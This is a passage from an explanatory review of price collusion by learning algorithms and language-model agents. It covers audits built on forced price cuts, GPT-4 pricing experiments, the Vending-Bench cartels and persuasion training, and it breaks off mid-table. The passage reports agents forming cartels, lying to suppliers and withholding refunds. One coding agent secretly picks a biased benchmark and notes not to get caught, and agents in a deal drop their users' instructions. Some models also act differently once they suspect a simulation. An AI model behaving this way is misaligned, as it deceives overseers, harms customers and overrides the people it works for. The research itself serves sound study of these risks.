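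Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, reply that the disagreement is about exploration. The programs that Asker and colleagues used for comparison, which updated only their estimate for the price they charged, explored mechanically instead of at random. One way to explore mechanically is to start every estimate too high. Each price then does worse than estimated when the program tries it, so the program moves on to another. If a price does badly by chance, perhaps because the rival was trying a low price at that moment, the program may never try it again.

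In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023), Calvano and colleagues accept that programs can reach high prices even where collusion is impossible. They call collusion genuine when rewards and punishments sustain the high price, and spurious when the programs have merely failed to find a profitable price cut. They argue that programs with random exploration learn the genuine kind, citing how the programs respond to forced price cuts and how profits fall when the programs put little weight on future earnings.

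The distinction also suggests that one of the original 2020 results may be at least partly spurious. The programs colluded almost perfectly when they started with large, equal estimates and never explored at random, so their exploration was mechanical. The main experiment's result is better supported, because programs without memory or concern for the future earned little extra profit in it. If failure to explore were the whole explanation, those programs should have kept prices high too.

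### A learner without a learning rival

A Q-learner that is the only learner in its market should eventually come close to the most profitable price. The demand formula gives that price whether the seller has no competitor or has a rival that follows a fixed rule.

| What the learner faces | Most profitable price |
|---|---|
| No rival | 1.80 |
| A rival that always charges 1.47 | 1.47 |
| A rival that picks from the 15 prices at random | 1.58 |
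| A rival that always charges 1.93 | 1.66 |

In the replication by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, trained pairs of programs charged about 1.78 on average, almost the price a seller would charge with no rival at all. Competition didn't bring the price down, which needs explaining because undercutting would be profitable. If a rival always charged the joint monopoly price, a learner could earn 0.412 per period instead of 0.338 by charging 1.66.

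In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud retrained one pricing program while its partner kept its old policy. The retrained program learned to exploit its partner, but only if the two had been colluding. So at least some colluding programs could have earned more by changing their strategy, and they learned to do so once their partner stopped adapting.

A learner can come to keep its price high even against a rival that follows a fixed rule, if that rule responds to price cuts. Suppose the rival is a script that copies the learner's last price, and both can charge only 1.47 or 1.93. The learner earns 0.338 per period if it always charges the high price, 0.223 if it always charges the low one, and an average of 0.243 if it alternates. A learner that explores enough and gives enough weight to future profits should therefore settle on the high price.

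## Tests of whether high prices are enforced

Tran and Yu trained a small language model against a rival that copied its last price, then had two copies of the trained model compete. Both charged 2.00, slightly more than the monopoly price of 1.925. When they trained the same model against a rival that kept undercutting it, two copies usually charged 2.00 as well.

Prices and profits were therefore not enough to distinguish the two kinds of pair. The difference appeared only when the researchers forced one firm to cut its price by 10 percent. If the models had trained against the copier, the other firm ignored the cut, and the cut was profitable. If they had trained against the undercutter, the other firm matched the cut, and the cut lost money in some training runs.

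### Three causes of the same price

The price index used here is 0 at the one-period Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. The same value can have at least three causes. A program may add a fixed markup to its cost whatever its rival does. It may have learned something false about its market, like the traders that wrongly ranked large orders below small ones. Or it may keep its price high because its rival would punish a cut.

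The remedy depends on why prices are high. New instructions or more training can change a fixed markup, and a program that misreads its market needs better information about what other prices would earn. Better information doesn't help when a credible threat of retaliation keeps prices high, because undercutting really would be unprofitable. The remedy then has to change how the programs respond to each other.

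Researchers have also looked for punishment in ordinary play by checking whether a firm's price follows its rival's previous price. But firms that only maximize current profit also follow each other, because when a rival cuts its price, the most profitable reply is usually a somewhat lower price. Tran and Yu told a language model to consider only the current period, which removed any reason to punish. Its prices still followed its rival's about twice as closely as Fish and others had found for GPT-4.

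### One forced price cut in a copied market

Tran and Yu propose a four-part audit. In the central part, researchers copy a running market, including each program's history and notes and all future random draws. They lower one firm's price in the copy for a single period, then let both versions continue and compare them to see the effect of the cut.

The shared random draws matter because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. In trial runs without a forced cut, the two versions agreed in 94 to 98 percent of calls to a model that the researchers ran themselves. They agreed in only 23 to 45 percent of calls through OpenAI's interface, which makes those results noisier.

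In the paper's example, both firms charge 1.81, but in the copy, firm A has to charge 1.63 for one period. Under the demand formula from the pricing experiment, this raises A's profit in that period from 0.328 to 0.367. A then returns to 1.81, and whether the cut was worthwhile depends on how the other firm, B, responds. The last column gives A's total gain as a share of one period's Nash profit, assuming a discount factor of 0.95 and that both firms charge 1.81 afterwards.

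| B's next price | A's profit in that period | A's total gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1.81 (ignores the cut) | 0.328 | +0.18 |
| 1.73 (follows only as far as current profit justifies) | 0.286 | 0.00 |
| 1.63 (matches the cut) | 0.230 | −0.24 |

B's response is the fall in B's price divided by the fall in A's, so fully matching A's cut counts as 1. At this price, a firm that only maximizes current profit would have a response of 0.43. To count as punishment, B's response must be clearly larger than that, and A's cut must be unprofitable. Tran and Yu call such a response enforcement regardless of the rule that produces it, so a program that just copies its rival's price can enforce a cartel.

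### Placebos, changes of scale and known punishers

The second part of the audit uses placebos, which are agents that cannot collude because they trade alone or consider only the current period. In one of these tests, a language-model trader responded more to the mention of possible rivals in its prompt than to an actual rival. Telling a lone trader that others might share its information raised its aggressiveness by 0.30, on a scale where the best choice for a lone trader is 1. Adding an actual rival changed its aggressiveness by −0.07, which is within the margin of error, although in equilibrium it should have fallen to 0.71.

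The third part changes the scale of the market. If every price, cost and valuation is ten times larger, an equilibrium price is too, and its index stays the same. But a fixed markup does not scale with the market, so its index changes. With a cost of 1, a program that adds 0.50 charges 1.50, and its index is 0.06. With a cost of 10, it charges 10.50, far below the new Nash price of 14.73, and its index is −0.94.

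In trading, the scale is the amount of random trading, s. Suppose each of two traders orders b times the security's value at every s. If the market maker's pricing rule stays at its competitive level, the collusion index is

4(1 − √2 × b/s).

With b = 0.88, this gives an index of −6.0 when s = 0.5 and +1.5 when s = 2. Two untrained copies of the language model Qwen3-8B scored −5.1 and +1.4 in those markets, so the same habit could look like fierce competition in one market and a cartel in the other. The test can expose a fixed rule, but it can't prove that a program responds to its rival. For example, a program that always charges twice its cost ignores its rival, yet it has the same index in any currency.

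Finally, the researchers checked that the audit detects agents known to punish. Qwen3-8B, instructed to hold the monopoly price and answer any cut with a period at the Nash price, lowered its price by 1.72 times the forced cut, and the forced cut lost money. The check failed for traders that could see only the total of all orders. Despite instructions to punish, they reacted to random trades and showed no significant response to a real deviation. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that agents don't punish when they can't see each other's actions.

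### What each agent had learned

The table shows the main results in the pricing market. For the trained language models it gives the first of several training runs.

| Agent | Price index | Response to a cut | Effect on the firm that cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 0.73 | 1.30 | Loses |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained in self-play | 0.06 | 0.00 | Loses slightly |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against the copier | 1.17 | 0.00 | Gains |
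| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against the cheater | 1.16 | 1.00 | Loses |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 1.86 | 0.09 | Gains |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 1.23 | 1.01 | No clear effect |

The Q-learners punished undercutting, which supports the original finding by Calvano and colleagues. They also cut their prices after a forced price rise, as in the replication by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso. Q-learning traders ignored deviations in the baseline trading market. They reacted when there was very little random trading, but too weakly to make the deviation unprofitable.

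Tran and Yu trained their language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model plays a group of sessions with the same random draws, and training makes an action more likely if it earned more than the group's average. Before training, the main model, Qwen3-0.6B (about 0.6 billion parameters), charged far more than the monopoly price and did not respond to its rival.

In self-play, the model learned to charge its cost plus 0.50, which happens to be close to the Nash price. All but 2 of 8,000 prices followed this rule. Its price did not respond to forced cuts. A copy of the model never undercut it systematically, so it had no incentive to link its price to its rival's. The cut in the table lost money only because the price was already near the competitive level.

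Against the copier, the model learned to keep its price high in all three training runs. It was deterred from cutting its own price, but it never had to respond to a cut because the copier never cuts first. Two such models could each have gained by undercutting the other.

The cheating rival charged the monopoly price by default but cut it by 10 to 25 percent in about half of all periods. The model learned to match those cuts one period later. This was profitable because the rival had often returned to the monopoly price by then, and the most profitable reply to that price is about 1.66, close to the rival's typical cut price. Matching the cuts resembles retaliation, but it didn't stop the cheating. When the model competed against a copy of itself, the same habit did work as a punishment.

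Training against the cheater didn't always work. Seven of the nine runs produced pairs that kept prices high, and in four of those seven, a 10 percent price cut lost money, though only narrowly in two. In the other two runs, the copies pushed each other's prices down to cost or below, although these models had behaved much like the other seven in training.

The enforcement was also weak, because the models charged more than the monopoly price. Under the demand formula, a model that cuts its price by 5 percent from 2.00 gains 0.23 of a period's Nash profit, then loses 0.21 when the cut is matched in the next period. A 10 percent cut gains 0.39 and loses 0.43, and a 20 percent cut gains 0.42 and loses 0.85. Matching therefore deters large cuts but not small ones, which is what Tran and Yu found. When they trained one of the enforcing models for longer in self-play, even a 10 percent cut became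 slightly profitable.

### The training rival and the strategies a model tries

These experiments come close to the control that much of the earlier evidence lacks, because they kept the model, the market and the reward the same while changing the rival. The model learned a fixed markup, deterrence or matching depending on the rival, so competition alone was not enough to teach it to punish. It also didn't need a learning opponent, since the copier and the cheater were fixed scripts. But it had to value later profits, because a version rewarded only for the current period settled near the Nash price.

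No language model learned unaided to hold the monopoly price and answer cheating with a price war, although this would have earned about 5 percent more than matching. To start a war, the model had to answer a cheat with a price at least 0.1 below both the cheat and the Nash price, which would have stopped the rival from cheating for ten periods. In each run, the main model tried this only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 answers to a cheat. GRPO can't reinforce an action that is missing from the group, and it provides no learning signal when all the sessions in a group are alike.

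To test this explanation, Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the model's answers with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen the war itself. The model learned the price war in all four runs and used it in 30 to 58 percent of its own answers. When the researchers left the forced wars out of the training updates, the model didn't learn them. In three of the four runs, however, copies of the model started wars only in situations like those where the researchers had forced them.

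Q-learners, which try every available price, learned the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but with thirty times as much experience. With a similar amount, they learned it in only one of 50 runs. A model may therefore fail to learn a harmful strategy because it hasn't tried it. A later version that explores more or starts with different habits could still learn it.

### Prompted models

Prompted models rarely punished. In 140 tests of language-model traders not instructed to punish, two responses were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. Of nine prompted models in the pricing market, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions.

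GPT-5.2 kept written plans, some of which included a rule to match any price cut. The researchers rebuilt one of the cartel-like sessions with the same plans but told the model to consider only current profit. It then matched about 40% of a price cut, as a firm that maximizes current profit would, whereas in the original session it had matched cuts in full. So the written rule was not enough to produce punishment when the model was told to ignore future profits.

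The models' statements were generally a poor guide to how they acted. Some of the other models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 percent of their responses but never retaliated when a rival cut its price.

### How far the results reach

The trained models had at most 4 billion parameters, and both markets were highly simplified. With only nine training runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share that enforce high prices runs from 14 to 79 percent. Three of nine pairs based on other models and trained against the same cheater enforced high prices. The results are better evidence that a rival faced in training can matter than of how often enforcement will emerge.

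The audit could miss a program that punishes persistent undercutting but not a single price cut. It also requires a market that researchers can copy. For a program already in use, they would have to build a replica or compare similar real markets, and either would make the results less certain.

### Harm without enforcement

Buyers pay 2.00 in both kinds of high-priced pair, 36 percent more than the Nash price, whether or not anyone would punish a cut.

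Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) focus on price levels in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. They avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, but argue that prices well above the Nash level should still concern competition authorities. In their market, all customers buy from the cheaper seller. Two UCB programs, which learn only from their own profits, kept prices near the allowed maximum, at 0.93 on a scale where 0 is the sellers' cost. In some markets with two language models, one set a high price and the other regularly undercut it, yet both stayed above cost. Such a market could pass an audit for enforcement even though its buyers were overpaying.

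Whether prices stayed high also depended on how a firm used the model. Agents that set a price every period from a full record of past prices could keep prices high against copies of themselves, while those that worked from summaries of their own profits and assigned probabilities to a range of prices moved toward competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors can't judge a pricing agent from its prompt and underlying model alone.

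### Auditing a seller's records

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that doesn't ask about punishment. They treat a seller as non-colluding if its prices are close to the most profitable ones given the conditions it faced, including its rivals' prices. The measure is calibrated regret, the same idea as swap regret in the theory of learning sellers. If a seller with cost c charged pₜ in round t and would have sold xₜ(p) at price p, its regret over T rounds is

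max over σ of (1/T) Σ [(σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ)],

where σ is a rule that replaces every use of one price with another.

In one example, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's valuations of the two products are random numbers between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, and the collusive prices are about 0.60 and 0.66. At the collusive prices, the first seller earns about 0.171 per round. It could have earned 0.177 by charging 0.52, so its regret is about 0.006. At the competitive prices, its regret is close to zero.

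Comparing the seller's profit only with that of the best single price would be too lenient. Suppose the seller can recognize buyers with low valuations. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66 to match its rival. No single price would earn more, because the low price brings in so many extra sales. But the seller would earn more if it replaced 0.66 with 0.60, and calibrated regret includes that missed profit.

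The auditor has to estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. In the original method, the seller varies its prices at random and records the probability of each one. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) also allows for prices that the seller never charged. It assumes the highest demand consistent with the data, so missing information counts against the seller.

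Both high-priced pairs of small language models would fail this test if the auditor knew their costs, since each firm could have earned more in any period by charging less. The test therefore can't distinguish enforced prices from unenforced ones, but it would flag the overpricing in both. It would also flag a seller that charges too little by mistake, which doesn't harm buyers. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because profit-seeking firms can easily obtain software that optimizes well.

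The regret audit has the advantage of using data from the actual market. Hartline and colleagues argue that tests on simulated inputs can miss situations that arise later, and that a firm could design its program to behave well only during the test, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions. The same objections apply to tests that force price cuts in a copy of the market. But the audit needs a lot of data, so it best suits online markets with frequent sales.

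The audit also depends on knowing the seller's costs, because a price that is too high for a low-cost producer may be right for a high-cost one. Hartline and colleagues simulated Q-learners that had settled on high prices. At the true cost of 0.1, one seller's estimated regret was about 0.012, so it would fail an audit with a threshold of 0.006. If the regulator also accepted 0.3 as a plausible cost, the estimate would drop to about 0.003 and the seller would pass. The regulator would then have to investigate the seller's real costs, which pricing data alone can't establish.

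## Language models placed in competition without further training

A prompted model learns from a rival only through its context, which is the text it receives with each request, such as past prices, emails from rivals and its own notes. Tests without further training therefore mostly reveal tendencies the model already had, which can appear within a few rounds.

### Two prompts and two price levels

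Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed pairs of GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learning. Each run lasted 300 periods, whereas the Q-learning programs had needed at least several hundred thousand to settle. In every period, an agent received its cost, up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and the plans it had written in the previous period. It then explained its reasoning, wrote new plans and set a price. The researchers didn't give the agents the demand formula or tell them that their rival was a program, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

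The researchers told every agent to make long-run profit its top priority and varied only the few lines that came next. In one version, they told the agent to explore different strategies but to avoid anything that would "undermine profitability". In the other, they suggested risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither version mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

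The researchers ran each version 21 times and averaged the last 50 periods. Both prompts produced prices above the one-period Nash equilibrium. The prompt that stressed profitability led to much higher prices, sometimes above the joint monopoly level, and to total profits close to the monopoly maximum.

The second prompt seems to have lowered prices by changing what the agents paid attention to, rather than by telling them something they didn't know. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the first prompt whether a lower price usually sells more, the agents consistently said yes. It is unclear which words made the difference, because the two prompts differed in several ways.

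The agents may also have set high prices because each priced as though it had no rival, which is hard to rule out. The researchers chose GPT-4 because it had been the best of the models they tested at pricing as a monopolist. A seller with no rival would charge about 1.80 in this market, far above the two-firm Nash price of 1.47, so an agent that ignored its rival would look collusive. Ignoring the rival can't explain prices above the joint monopoly level of 1.93, but a cartel that maximized its profits wouldn't charge those prices either.

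The result is fairly robust. It held when the researchers added noise, made demand uneven or told the agents to discount the future. It also held for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Agents bidding in first-price auctions behaved similarly.

### What thoughts of a price war did to prices

The agents' written plans offer some evidence about why prices stayed high. Of the 88,419 sentences in those plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than starting one. About 60 percent of the 221 came from agents with the prompt that led to higher prices.

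A model's explanation of its behavior may not give the real cause, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the stated reasons affected prices. They returned each of the 42 runs to 12 different early periods, erased the agent's notes, and inserted a single sentence about avoiding price wars. Repeating this for both agents with three different sentences gave 3,024 new prices to compare with the originals. Sentences about avoiding price wars raised prices by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting the rival lowered them by 0.038.

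The researchers erased the notes in both tests, yet prices moved in opposite directions, so the content of the inserted sentences must have mattered, not just the erasure. This is good evidence that plans influence prices, but weaker evidence that fear of a price war explains the high prices, because fewer than three in a thousand sentences expressed that fear and the effect was less than a tenth of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices. Inserting the price-war sentences also had less effect on agents with the high-price prompt (0.020, against 0.058). Fish and colleagues suggest that those agents were already avoiding price wars without writing about it.

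They also estimated how closely an agent followed its rival, using

price now = constant + a × own last price + b × rival's last price.

For the prompt with higher prices, a was 0.484 and b was 0.103. If the rival cut its price by 0.10 for one period, the agent would lower its own by about 0.010 in the next period and 0.005 in the one after. With the other prompt, a was 0.280 and b was only 0.022. Fish and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with reward and punishment, but at typical collusive prices a firm that cares only about current profit would follow its rival about four times as closely. In later tests with forced price cuts, prompted models rarely punished.

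The source of these behaviors is unknown. Fish and colleagues suggest that models may even learn collusive pricing from public documents about antitrust cases. A seller who asks the model about collusion may be falsely reassured. In October 2024, ChatGPT answered that it would not help a user collude with other sellers.

### Copies of one model and groups of different models

In most of these runs, both firms used the same model with the same prompt, which real competitors might not do. Fish and colleagues report that prices stayed high when the firms used different kinds of pricing agents, but other work from 2026 finds that collusion is weaker when the agents differ.

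Anthropic found that copies of a model make very similar choices. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Two sellers this similar might arrive at the same high price without discussing it. However, similarity can also break up cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

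Anthropic also ran a pricing game with three to eight agents, each with the same wholesale cost and instructions to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Nobody had told them to form a cartel, so their willingness to collude must have come largely from earlier training.

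After Anthropic removed the direct channels, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is less complete. Perfect competition also leads sellers with interchangeable products and equal costs to charge identical prices, but close to cost. Identical prices suggest collusion only if they are also high, and Anthropic's post doesn't give the price levels or the number of games.

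### A year of competing vending machines

Vending-Bench gives the models much more freedom. In the solo version, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make money. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Its score is its final bank balance. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

In the Arena version, the models can also email, trade with and pay one another. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that in the July round the models used human names and knew that their rivals were also models, but not which ones. They could report problems to a "management" address, which always replied that it might or might not act, and never did. So the models could make explicit agreements, but no outside authority would enforce or punish them.

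In February, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel with all three of its rivals in the Arena. According to Claude World, they agreed to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

In June, Andon Labs ran five Arena games among Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every cartel but finished last. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, while GPT-5.5 never did.

Part of the difference was that Fable 5 sent its rivals about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did. But Andon Labs calculated that the share of emails about coordination was also more than twice as high, so volume doesn't explain the whole difference. The gap between the two models in the company's other business simulations (cartels in 9 of 12 runs against 4 of 12) is not conclusive. If both models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

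### A one-cent betrayal

In the July round, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The models were buying drinks for $1.50, and Sol proposed that none of them sell the drinks for less than $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14.

Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. It accused Sol of manipulation but decided not to report it because it considered Sol's move competitive, not fraudulent. Сизов recounts that when Opus 5 then matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to management and demanded a penalty or disqualification.

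Simple theory predicts that a cartel member will cheat this way when customers choose the cheapest machine. Sol gave up only one cent per bottle and won its rival's customers. But buyers gained little. After Opus 5 responded, both machines charged $2.14, one cent below the agreed minimum and still 64 cents above cost. Counting broken agreements would therefore be a poor way to measure whether competition had returned.

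Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times in the September round and rejected it every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, the other models in that round, didn't collude either. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 played the same version of the test, so competition alone isn't enough to make models collude.

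### What the balances show

Some press reports overstate how profitable the July cartels were. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives Opus 5's average balance "across a simulated year of competitive vending machine operation" as $11,182. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) also presents that figure as the winning score against Sol and Kimi K3. The leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists $11,182 as Opus 5's solo score. In the Arena, Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000. Sol had about $7,400 and Kimi K3 about $3,200, according to TechFeed.

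| Model | Solo balance | Arena balance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Every model in the table earned less when competing with rivals than when running alone, including Opus 5, which formed cartels. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 when each ran alone but more in the Arena, where it refused to collude. The two models faced different opponents there, so the comparison doesn't prove that cartels reduced earnings. Measuring a cartel's effect on earnings would require running the same three models with and without the ability to email each other.

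### Lies told without rival sellers

Only the cartels needed other sellers. In the solo version, models also lied to suppliers and refused to pay customers refunds they owed.

Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer ordering more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. The model had in fact bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order. The supplier cut its price by 40 percent. The model's review of the year listed avoiding refunds as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars.

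Because models also misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Most of the earlier evidence on deception, including Cicero's broken promises, could not meet this test.

Several solo runs from September pass the test:

- Opus 5.5 took the prices it had really paid, reduced them by about a fifth, and presented them to a new supplier as what its previous distributor had charged.
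- In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00. That was the discount its own supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the invented price.
- Grok 4.7 told a supplier that another wholesaler charged $2.45, when the real price was $2.55. It also wrote a policy into its notes of concealing shipments that suppliers had sent twice by mistake.
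- GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it had never paid for and sold stock that it had promised to withdraw.

The models told suppliers these lies even though no other seller was competing with them. The solo version still involves conflict, because the buyer and the supplier want different prices. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also notes that the designers deliberately included adversarial suppliers. The solo runs therefore show that models can lie without a rival in the same business, but they don't establish whether models would do so with no opponent.

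Opus 5.5 rejected every cartel but still lied to suppliers and withheld refunds, which suggests that models can lie without colluding.

### Models that earned money honestly

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest solo balance in the September comparison, $15,515, and Andon Labs says it never lied. GPT-5.5 also did well without misconduct, and the competing prices it quoted to suppliers were real. In the June Arena, GPT-5.5 finished ahead of Fable 5 while turning down every cartel.

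Other results are less encouraging. Opus 4.8, in which Andon Labs found no deception, performed worse than its predecessors. Opus 5.5 stopped forming cartels and earned less in its solo runs than Opus 5. Cartels were impossible in solo runs, however, so something else must explain the drop. GPT-6 Sol, the first GPT model that Andon Labs found lying to suppliers, reached 93 percent of Astra's balance and cost about an eighth as much to run.

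These comparisons don't show how much honesty affects a model's earnings, because the models differ in many other ways. They do show that a model can get the top score without lying, so a developer doesn't necessarily have to choose between a profitable agent and an honest one. To find out whether Astra would have earned even more by lying, researchers could instruct one model to be honest in half its runs and compare the two halves.

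### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents in Vending-Bench compete for money, but agents can also become rivals by accident. This happened when Claude agents had to convert one codebase to different programming languages. In each episode, three copies of the same model worked for four hours, and no agent knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

All the models soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They then locked one another out of the machine and disguised their own code. Each defense prompted a more aggressive attack, so this was escalation in the strict sense, unlike the fighting over apples in Gathering.

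Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by outcome. Some ended by force, when one agent locked out the rest, and some by passivity, when all but one gave up. Others ended in a truce, when all the agents agreed on a resolution. The remaining episodes never settled. Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. With the newest model, Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

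The 98 percent figure understates Mythos 5's use of force because it records only how each episode ended. In some of those episodes, one agent won by force before giving the others back their access. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily cooperate better, since they can also use force more quickly.

Some truces had problems of their own. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to compare how fast the program ran in each language and keep the fastest version. The agent assigned Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but probably favor Rust, and reminded itself not to get caught doing so. The others accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. That ended the fighting, but two users would have found their work dropped under a deal they hadn't approved. In other successful episodes, the agents removed their harmful code, explained the conflict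 and asked a person to decide, which seems clearly better.

### How much the clash of goals explains

A lone agent couldn't have fought this conflict, so the more informative comparison is with agents that share a machine without being in conflict. Anthropic ran a close approximation in another experiment, where groups of 10 to 80 agents, including several of the same models, built a single computer game together in shared code. The older models produced many incompatible changes that nobody combined, and some of the newer ones avoided the problem by rarely editing each other's files. Anthropic describes this as poor coordination and reports no sabotage.

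This suggests that the incompatible instructions triggered the attacks, and that sharing code alone did not. But the game builders also knew about one another and had a forum for discussion, whereas the agents in the language conflict had to guess why their work kept disappearing, and they assumed the others were hostile. When they recognized that the others had different instructions, they could often stop. Part of the escalation may therefore have come from not knowing who the other agents were or what they had been told to do, rather than from the conflicting goals. Telling the agents at the start who else was working on the program, and why, would separate the two causes.

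Agents that share a scarce resource can also do damage without hostility. When Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with automatic requests, some as often as 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Li (August 2026) studied trading agents that email one another, labeled 12.6 percent of their emails as misaligned, and found that stronger models were no worse than weaker ones. This agrees with the mixed results in Vending-Bench, where a newer model sometimes behaved better than its predecessor and sometimes did not.

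Stronger models may be harder to deceive. In another test by Anthropic, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent could discover this only by noticing that the scout's reports contradicted the others. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent. Agents that are harder to deceive should reduce the reward for lying, but they won't help a customer who never receives a refund.

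### Whether the models were only playing a game

Many of these models could tell that their world wasn't real. *Claude Opus 4.6* (Manthorpe, 2026) reports that the model worked out that it was in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned in one run that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Vending-Bench also instructed the models to do "whatever it takes" to maximize their balance. Just as an honest person may bluff in a board game, a model that cheats simulated customers might treat real ones fairly.

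This objection applies strongly to the Vending-Bench results. Fable 5's remark is direct evidence that believing it was in a simulation sometimes affected its choices, and Andon Labs itself links many of the model's excuses to that belief.

The belief that nothing in the simulation counted doesn't explain all of Fable 5's behavior. The model called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run it considered presenting a price-fixing deal as "market stabilization". It would have had no need to disguise the deal if it thought nothing counted. It also refused to commit insurance fraud in the simulation, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act, not on how much harm it would do. One evaluation is weak evidence for that, but the refusal shows that the model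 didn't treat every act in the simulation as harmless.

Awareness of being tested could also make models look safer than they are. A model that suspects a safety test has a reason to behave well, so Opus 5.5's thirty refusals to collude might partly reflect better recognition of tests.

The concern that models behave worse when they recognize a simulation matters less for the pricing experiments. An agent that sets a high price to avoid a price war probably doesn't regard this as cheating, so knowing that the market is simulated wouldn't make it more willing to do it. The coding conflict is also harder to dismiss, because Anthropic designed it after seeing similar behavior in real use.

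Good behavior that depends on the model believing the stakes are real would be a weak safeguard for a company that deploys such a model. A real business and a simulation both supply the model with emails, prices and account balances, so it could mistake one for the other. Researchers could measure this risk by keeping the task fixed, varying how convincing the evidence of real customers is, and counting how often the model lies or fixes prices at each level.

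## Language models trained to win against rivals

A prompted model keeps the habits from its earlier training, but further training on the results of contests could change them. Companies have a reason to try this if more persuasive text wins customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models on the messages that a simulated audience preferred. The models became more persuasive, and in most tests they also became somewhat less truthful or more inflammatory.

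### Two drafts and twenty readers

The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters. Their three tasks were to write a sales pitch for an electronics product, a campaign speech for a congressional candidate, and a social media post about a news article. The prompts called for text that was persuasive but also faithful to the source.

For each item, a model wrote two drafts. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then simulated 20 readers, who each compared the drafts and chose one. Each reader had a short biography, and the published examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

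El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to reproduce the draft that most readers preferred and discarded the other. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what the readers had thought of both drafts. They trained each model once on 1,024 items per task and then had it write messages for 1,024 new ones.

The trained models usually beat their untrained versions. After rejection fine-tuning, Llama's sales pitches won 56.3 percent of comparisons, but Qwen's won only 50.1 percent. Qwen's social media posts gained the most, winning 57.5 percent after text feedback.

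A second OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for five problems. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged.

| Problem | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
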